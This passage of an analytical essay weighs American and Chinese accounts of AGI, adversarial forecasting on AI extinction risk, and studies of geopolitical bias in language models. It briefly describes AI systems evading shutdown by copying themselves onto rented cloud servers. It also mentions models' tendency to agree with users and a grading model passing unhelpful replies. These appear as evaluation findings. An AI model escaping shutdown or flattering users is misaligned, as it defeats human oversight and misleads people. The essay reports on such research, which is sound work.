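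The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried this on the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about the risk and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the participants read, debated and made forecasts. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

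Their main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. In one illustration, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and the chance of a certain event happening by 2030 at 20 percent. If the event happens, she will lower her risk estimate to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7 percent. These estimates are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. On average, she should expect no change in her estimate, but she can say beforehand how much each answer would change it.

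The two groups barely converged. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so for a reason unrelated to the project: politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. One of the best cruxes was whether outside evaluators would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, including avoiding being shut down outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

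Even that crux was ambiguous. A reader asked whether an AI would qualify by renting space from several cloud companies and restarting its copies there, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centers, which is much harder. If the two sides had not settled this beforehand, both could claim to have won.

The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. They differed over how fast the world usually changes and how far to trust an argument with many steps. They came much closer when asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the skeptics. However, the trial did not match the groups by background. Most of one side were generalists with good forecasting records, and staff at the project's funder had helped to pick the specialists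 on the other. Some of the gap between the concerned and the skeptics may therefore reflect their different professions.

An earlier contest also brought specialists and superforecasters together for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Results in other fields look a little better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Several in this last group had learned when each theory holds, which is useful even if nobody changes sides.

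As of December 2026, no published adversarial collaboration on AGI appears to have included participants from China. The closest thing is ordinary research cooperation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that in March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for the most advanced AI. Such meetings can produce the shared vocabulary that an adversarial collaboration would need, but they don't require participants to state in advance what would prove them wrong.

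A Chinese scholar would take a risk by signing a list of observations that would show that Beijing is racing. The organizers of the institute's 2023 trial did not name the people they quoted, and they changed every quotation to American spelling so that the spelling would not reveal who had written it. A Chinese and American project could reduce the risk by publishing its forecasts and arguments in the same way, though the participants would still have to trust the organizers, and probably one another.

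### Two think-tank essays side by side

*A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026) appeared on the website China-US Focus in June 2026. Lu Chuanying works on cyberspace at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government. The essay contrasts an American "model-centric path", on which a few large companies try to reach AGI by building ever more capable models, with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path", on which the state coordinates computing power, data and applications so that AI spreads through the economy.

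*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which came out eleven weeks after Lu's essay, is a reasonable American counterpart. Jacob Stokes wrote it for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He and Lu both study security policy and write for people who follow it, and his executive summary, like Lu's essay, takes a few minutes to read.

Even when matched, the two accounts differ in purpose. Stokes advises the US government and recommends, among other things, preparing to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". Lu advises nobody and sounds more detached. A Chinese scholar with similar advice for Beijing would hardly publish it on a website for foreign readers, so we can infer little from the absence of such advice about what Lu or Lu's colleagues recommend at home.

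The choice of Stokes also affects the outcome. Graylin is American too, but he agrees with Lu about much of what China is doing. He compares AI to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his view, the United States is chasing the stag by itself while China collects hares. If Graylin replaced Stokes in the comparison, the two countries would appear to agree, and if Segal did, they would appear further apart. Whoever makes the comparison has to decide which American view matters most, and can at least say how another choice would change the result.

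A comparison reveals more when it asks the same questions of both sides. Lu calls both paths rational choices under different institutions and stages of development, which treats the two governments alike. But Lu never mentions the shortage of chips as a cause of China's path, though American controls and limited funds surely had some effect. Lu also warns that the American path concentrates computing power and data in a few companies, and credits the Chinese path with "stability and controllability". Treating the two paths alike would mean also asking whether concentrated power is dangerous in a state.

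Lu also uses different standards of evidence for the two countries. According to the essay, the United States began laying the groundwork for AGI in 2016 with the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, while China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". The White House report said that general AI was at least decades away. If that report counts as groundwork, so do the Politburo's 2023 call for *tongyong rengong zhineng* and the use of that phrase in the new Five-Year Plan. Lu can deny that the phrase means AGI, but would then have to read the American report just as strictly.

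Stokes uses four "lenses" to work out how far China is pursuing AGI, but he doesn't examine the United States in the same way and assumes that AGI guides Silicon Valley. His recommendations are also one-sided, since he wants the United States to keep its technology from helping Chinese AI but to prepare to take China's. Bloor's rule doesn't forbid this because it covers only explanations, but anyone who applied the same tests to both sides would ask whether Stokes would accept the same advice for Beijing. He might answer that a democracy can be trusted with more power, and whoever is comparing the accounts would then have to judge whether that justifies the difference.

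The next step is to summarize each account in terms its author would accept. Lu might accept that AGI is too uncertain and expensive to leave to markets, that the state should make long exploration affordable without choosing the technology, and that neither country's approach to this is simply better. Stokes might accept that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because a country would have to turn it into wealth and power, and that Washington must manage both rivalry and cooperation. Only Lu and Stokes could confirm these summaries. Even so, they remove one supposed disagreement, because Stokes does not hold the simple race account. He writes that AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet", which is close to Lu's view.

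Vignettes could show how close the two accounts are. Suppose Lu and Stokes each rate fictional governments from 1 to 5 on how hard they are pursuing AGI. One government pays for robots in a thousand factories and also supports a laboratory that wants to build AGI. Lu gives both this government and China a 2, while Stokes gives both a 4. Since both place China level with the same fictional government, they differ only in how they use the word "pursuing". The result would mean less if Lu applied a gentler standard to China than to an invented country, and there would be no independent measure to check the ratings against.

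An adversarial collaboration between Lu and Stokes would have to start from a real disagreement. One candidate is why China spreads its computing power across many uses. If the reason is institutions and strategy, as Lu argues, Chinese companies should keep doing so even when chips become plentiful. If the reason is a shortage of chips, they should then start building clusters as large as the American ones. Lu and Stokes could agree now on how many chips would count as plentiful, how large a cluster would have to be and how long to wait. The answer would settle a factual question and improve some forecasts.

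A question of value would remain. Lu says that the American path promises faster breakthroughs and the Chinese path more stability, and that there is no simple ranking of the two. Whether Lu means this as a finding or is just being polite, a government choosing between them has to decide how much delay it would accept in return for more control, and whom it would trust to exercise that control. Anyone who ranks the paths is also answering those questions, and should state those answers along with the ranking.

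## Whether language models can serve as neutral judges

Comparing Lu with Stokes fairly takes a lot of reading, which analysts increasingly leave to language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. A model can translate a Chinese policy, summarize it and score its arguments in seconds. Unlike a visiting researcher, it doesn't need a visa, and a ministry can't cut off its access to the archives. For these reasons, it might look like the third party that the two governments lack.

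American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and some of these companies are parties to the dispute. For example, an analyst who asks Claude to assess Amodei's essay is consulting a product of Amodei's company. Researchers can test a model for bias by changing only a detail that shouldn't affect its answer, such as the author's nationality or the language of the question.

### The same words from a different author

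Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the stated author of short texts. They used four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, a model from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek Reasoner. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including pandemic lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. Each then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

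When the models saw no author, their average agreement with the statements was above 90 percent, regardless of which model wrote or rated them. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that models do not simply carry their developers' national ideologies. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models rated only statements written by models, not texts such as a Global Times editorial or a speech by Bessent. On Taiwan, the models diverged even when they saw no author. DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement was 91.7 percent with its own statements and only 56.3 percent with Grok 2's.

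Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, the Chinese model. Its agreement fell by about 6 percent across all topics and by about 24 percent on international politics. On that topic, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 percent and o3-mini's by less than 3 percent, while the fall in Mistral's could have been due to chance.

One statement called for recognizing Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 gave a case for universal public health care 95 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system.

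Germani and Spitale think this happens because the models assume that people share their government's position, and then judge what those people say by that position. They doubt that it reflects hostility toward foreigners. This would be a serious fault in a judge of the two accounts of AGI, because it would penalize people who depart from their government's line, such as the engineers on Zhihu who pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on American software.

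These models are now old. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, ran a similar test on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. Each scored two technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The prompt named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. In half of the experiment the model gave only a number, and in the other half it also had to give a short reason. These are the average scores for American and Chinese support:

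| | US support, number only | Chinese support, number only | US support, with reason | Chinese support, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

Asking for reasons, which people usually do to find out how a model reached its answer, changed the answers here. DeepSeek had treated the two countries alike but now showed a gap of 13 points between them, while Gemini's gap shrank from 35 points to 16.

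The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter. Who supports a policy can also be relevant to judging it. Chinese support lowered Claude Sonnet's score for the customs platform by 8 points and its score for the cyberattack system by 27. A government might well worry more about who learns of its weaknesses than about whose customs forms it uses. But the prompt didn't ask the models to judge the supporter, and a reader who saw only the score couldn't tell how much of it was based on the policy.

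### Asking every question backwards

Models also tend to agree with whatever a user says. If a model agrees that China is racing to AGI, its answer may reflect a view about China or only this tendency. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by also asking the reverse of every question.

One of their propositions was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The reverse said that it would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it. Answers ran from "strongly agree" (+2) to "strongly disagree" (−2). Since agreeing with the reverse favors China's position, the researchers changed the sign of that answer, so that a positive score always meant a leaning toward the United States. The average of the two scores is the leaning. Half the difference between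 them is the "swing", which measures how far the answer depends on the wording. Three invented models show how this works:

| | Proposition | Reverse, after changing the sign | Leaning | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | agree, +1 | agree, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a view | agree, +1 | disagree, +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Some of each | strongly agree, +2 | agree, −1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Someone who asked only the first question would think that the first two models had the same opinion.

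Guey and colleagues asked five Chinese models, five American models and one European model about seven topics, in English and Mandarin, 64 times in each form. Most of the 19,712 responses came from newer systems than those Germani and Spitale used, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Europe's Mistral agreed with propositions more than any other model, but its leaning was +0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Alibaba's Qwen had the same swing as Mistral but a leaning of −0.73, toward China.

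All five Chinese models leaned toward China, with an average of −0.75. The American models averaged +0.12, though some scored below zero. All 11 models leaned further toward China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. Asking in Portuguese moved the answers by only 0.12, so most of the shift comes from something about Mandarin and not from leaving English. One possible reason is that much of the Mandarin text models learn from reflects the Chinese government's views, but the experiment did not test this.

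The developer's country, the language of the question and the topic each explained about 9 percent of the variation in answers. Much of the rest came from differences between models built in the same country, so calling a model "Chinese" describes it poorly. The effects of country and language were nearly independent. If the average shift for Mandarin applied equally to both groups, American models would score about +0.54 in English and −0.30 in Mandarin, and Chinese models about −0.33 in English and −1.17 in Mandarin. A Beijing analyst who asks an American model in Mandarin would then get answers with nearly the same leaning as a Washington analyst who asks a Chinese model in English.

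A score of zero is not necessarily the right answer. When Guey and colleagues asked whether human activity has contributed more than natural variation to recent warming, some models scored the full +2 with no swing, a strong leaning that is also correct. On the dominance of the dollar, the American and Chinese groups of models both leaned toward China's position by about a point, and they may have been right. On technology and semiconductors, the topic closest to AGI, the American models averaged +0.87 and the Chinese ones +0.03. Judged by closeness to zero, the Chinese models were more neutral on that topic, but Guey and colleagues suspect that they were avoiding the subject.

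### Where a leaning comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The developer then shapes how it responds to people, a stage called post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less. Qwen 2.5 had close to even odds of favoring China before post-training and odds of about 18 to 1 afterward. Six of the seven models shifted toward their developer's country or region, though a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

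If post-training is the main source of a model's leaning, a company can change that leaning without collecting new data, and so can a government that regulates the company. A result from one version may not hold for the next. Bladon and Bent also found a less consistent effect of language than Guey and colleagues did. Five of the seven models Bladon and Bent tested moved toward China when the question was in Chinese, but Qwen and Baichuan, both Chinese models, moved away. The seven models were older and much smaller than those Guey and colleagues tested, which may explain the difference.

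### How closely models follow their countries

Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025), in *Echoes of Power*, compared longer answers by putting 50 questions about world politics, in English, to the public websites of ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1. They first asked each model how far the American and Chinese positions on each question would differ. ChatGPT predicted strong or extreme divergence on 30 questions and DeepSeek on 25, but the models' own answers were often much closer than that. Both called it misleading to describe the 2020 pandemic as caused by a "Chinese virus", and both said the United States had supported dictatorships in Latin America.

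DeepSeek refused six questions, including whether Taiwan belongs to China. Sometimes it began an answer and then replaced it with a suggestion to talk about mathematics or coding. Pacheco and colleagues infer that the website blocked the answer and that the model could produce one. They call such refusals "explicit bias", and think that "soft bias", a slant in emphasis, may do more harm because readers are less likely to notice it. For example, both models described Russia's war in Ukraine as widely condemned, but DeepSeek added a passage on China's call for peace talks and respect for every side's security concerns.

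The slant did not always favor the developer's country. When asked who won the war in Afghanistan, ChatGPT answered that the Taliban did. DeepSeek answered that there was no clear victory and listed what the United States had achieved. Pacheco and colleagues considered DeepSeek's answer closer to the American view.

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting Data* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four models read 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly had adopted since 1946 and choose whether to support them, oppose them or abstain. GPT-5 supported 97.3 percent of them and DeepSeek 37.8 percent. On resolutions since 2001, all four models were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. DeepSeek was closest to France, and the three American models were closest to Russia.

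GPT-5's votes are not enough to show that it favors Russia's positions. A government may accept the principle that opens a resolution on the right to food, as almost everyone does, but vote against the resolution because of a later clause on trade or the precedent it would set. The models had the text but not the governments' reasons for voting. GPT-5's votes may also reflect a general tendency to agree, which nobody tested by giving it the same resolutions in reverse. The experiment does show that a developer's home country is a poor guide to how its model will vote.

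The largest recent test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, for example by winning a license that a competitor holds, and varied the nationalities of the people involved. Models helped others take power from Americans more readily than they helped Americans take power from others, but they favored the United States when it gained power and nobody lost any. The differences were small, since swapping the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points, but they ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models.

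Averaging the judgments of an American and a Chinese model can cancel out their biases only where their errors differ, as with human analysts. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share some errors. When asked who caused the Armenian genocide, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave the same answer in almost the same words. The answer was correct, but the second model's agreement adds little independent evidence for it.

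### Eight ways to come closer

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that every model must favor some viewpoint. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. The people who write the training text and rate the model's answers have opinions too. And because a model's answers vary at random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased reply.

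They think developers should still try, since neutrality can be a matter of degree, as the philosopher Joseph Raz held. They describe eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the AI systems in use. Suppose somebody asks whether the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest:

| Technique | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| *A single answer* | | |
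| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | It offers a related fact, such as a definition of AGI | The reply may confuse, and the choice of fact can hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, answers grow long, and weak views can look as good as strong ones |
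| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A labeled answer can still mislead |
| *A whole system* | | |
| Uniform neutrality | Users in Washington and Beijing get the same answer | The answer ignores what a particular user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that matches their own views | Users become surer of what they already believed |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Knowing about a bias does not stop it from influencing people |
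| *All systems in use* | | |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Contradictory answers confuse people, some views never get a model, and unsafe models may spread |

Several of these techniques are incompatible. For example, a system cannot give everybody the same answer and also match each person's views. Matching each person's views, or reflective neutrality, would be especially bad for this dispute, because officials in Washington would hear that they are in a race and officials in Beijing would hear that they are not. It favors no user over another, but neither group would have its view challenged.

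Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, see such conflicts as a reason to keep several measures of neutrality instead of choosing one. They draw on Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and thought nobody could achieve the last. A model built to favor neither account of AGI might judge both by the same criteria and still help Washington if the race account met them better. Keeping the effects neutral would require hiding that result.

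The impossibility argument is therefore strongest against detachment and balance. It is much weaker against impartiality, since a model can apply one test to both sides and let the results differ. Fisher and colleagues sorted answers from four older models by technique, using mostly American questions, and did not measure whether the models applied the same test to each side. GPT-4o set out several views on 99 percent of questions about political opinions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on 21 percent. A model can list both accounts of AGI every time without checking whether either is true.

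Their proposed "political nutrition label" would be more useful to an analyst. Each label would list a model's leanings on several dimensions and where they might come from, with separate labels for different countries and languages. Guey and colleagues found that the same model can lean one way in English and another in Mandarin, so a single label would not be enough.

### What the laboratories measure

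Two American developers published their own tests for political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and compared how fully each model helped the two sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, some emotionally charged, to look for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and opinions that the model presents as its own. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models.

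Both companies had reasons to want good results. Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Even so, Anthropic's models did not come first, and the company released the test so that others could repeat it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Anthropic's test, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of a sample, while human graders agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. The high agreement between models could mean that they grade more carefully than people or that they share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed even though one reply only sounded helpful and did not do what the user had asked.

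Another approach is to ask people whether models seem neutral. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models sound more neutral. But people may find an answer neutral either because it is fair or because it commits to nothing.

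The main weakness of OpenAI's and Anthropic's political bias tests, for the dispute over AGI, is their choice of subjects. OpenAI drew its topics from American party platforms and cultural debates, though it says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. Anthropic says it concentrated on American politics and did not assess international contexts. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans fairly and still repeat an assumption about China that both parties share. Anthropic was still testing for political bias in 2026, but neither company appears to have published a test of how its models treat the American and Chinese accounts of AGI.

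### What an analyst can safely delegate

The evidence supports using models to sort texts if people check a sample. Guey and colleagues had an American and a Chinese model classify 1,505 free-text answers by which side each answer took, and the two models agreed on 97.9 percent. On 150 answers chosen for being hard to classify, the American model matched a human's classification 82.7 percent of the time and picked the opposite side in under 5 percent of cases. An analyst could reasonably use models to find which of a thousand speeches mention AGI, then read the doubtful ones herself.

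Judging arguments needs more precautions. An analyst who wants to know how well Lu and Stokes support their claims should first remove their names, employers and countries. That will not always hide the source, because an essay that recommends stealing AGI technology if China gets it first was clearly not written for the Chinese government. In such cases she can tell the model in one run that the author is American and in another that the author is Chinese. A 20-point difference between the scores for the same paragraph would show how much the label affects the model's judgment.

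She should also put each question in both directions, to a model from each country, in both languages, and with and without reasons. This makes 16 runs for each question before any repetition. She will learn more from the range of the answers than from their average. By the rough estimate above, the four combinations of country and language average about −0.3 on the scale that Guey and colleagues used, and she has no reason to prefer that to zero or +0.5. If the answers to a question change with the language, she has to settle it some other way.

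A comparison of models should also report missing answers. DeepSeek's website refused to compare its answers with ChatGPT's on 12 of the 50 questions in *Echoes of Power*, many of them on subjects sensitive in China. An average that left those questions out would make the two models look more alike than they are. Developers often let programmers use a model without the public website's filters, so a researcher should record how she accessed the model, along with its version and the date.

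Models are most useful for claims she can check. If a model's claim is that Lu never mentions the chip shortage, or that a Chinese translation of Amodei's essay lacks a paragraph, she can open the text to check, so the model's leaning no longer matters. She cannot check a verdict on which account of AGI is right by opening a text. None of these studies tested such verdicts, and relying on one would bring back Zhuangzi's problem of who judges the judge. She would also have to choose the model, and if she kept switching models until she got a verdict she liked, she would be relying on her own judgment.
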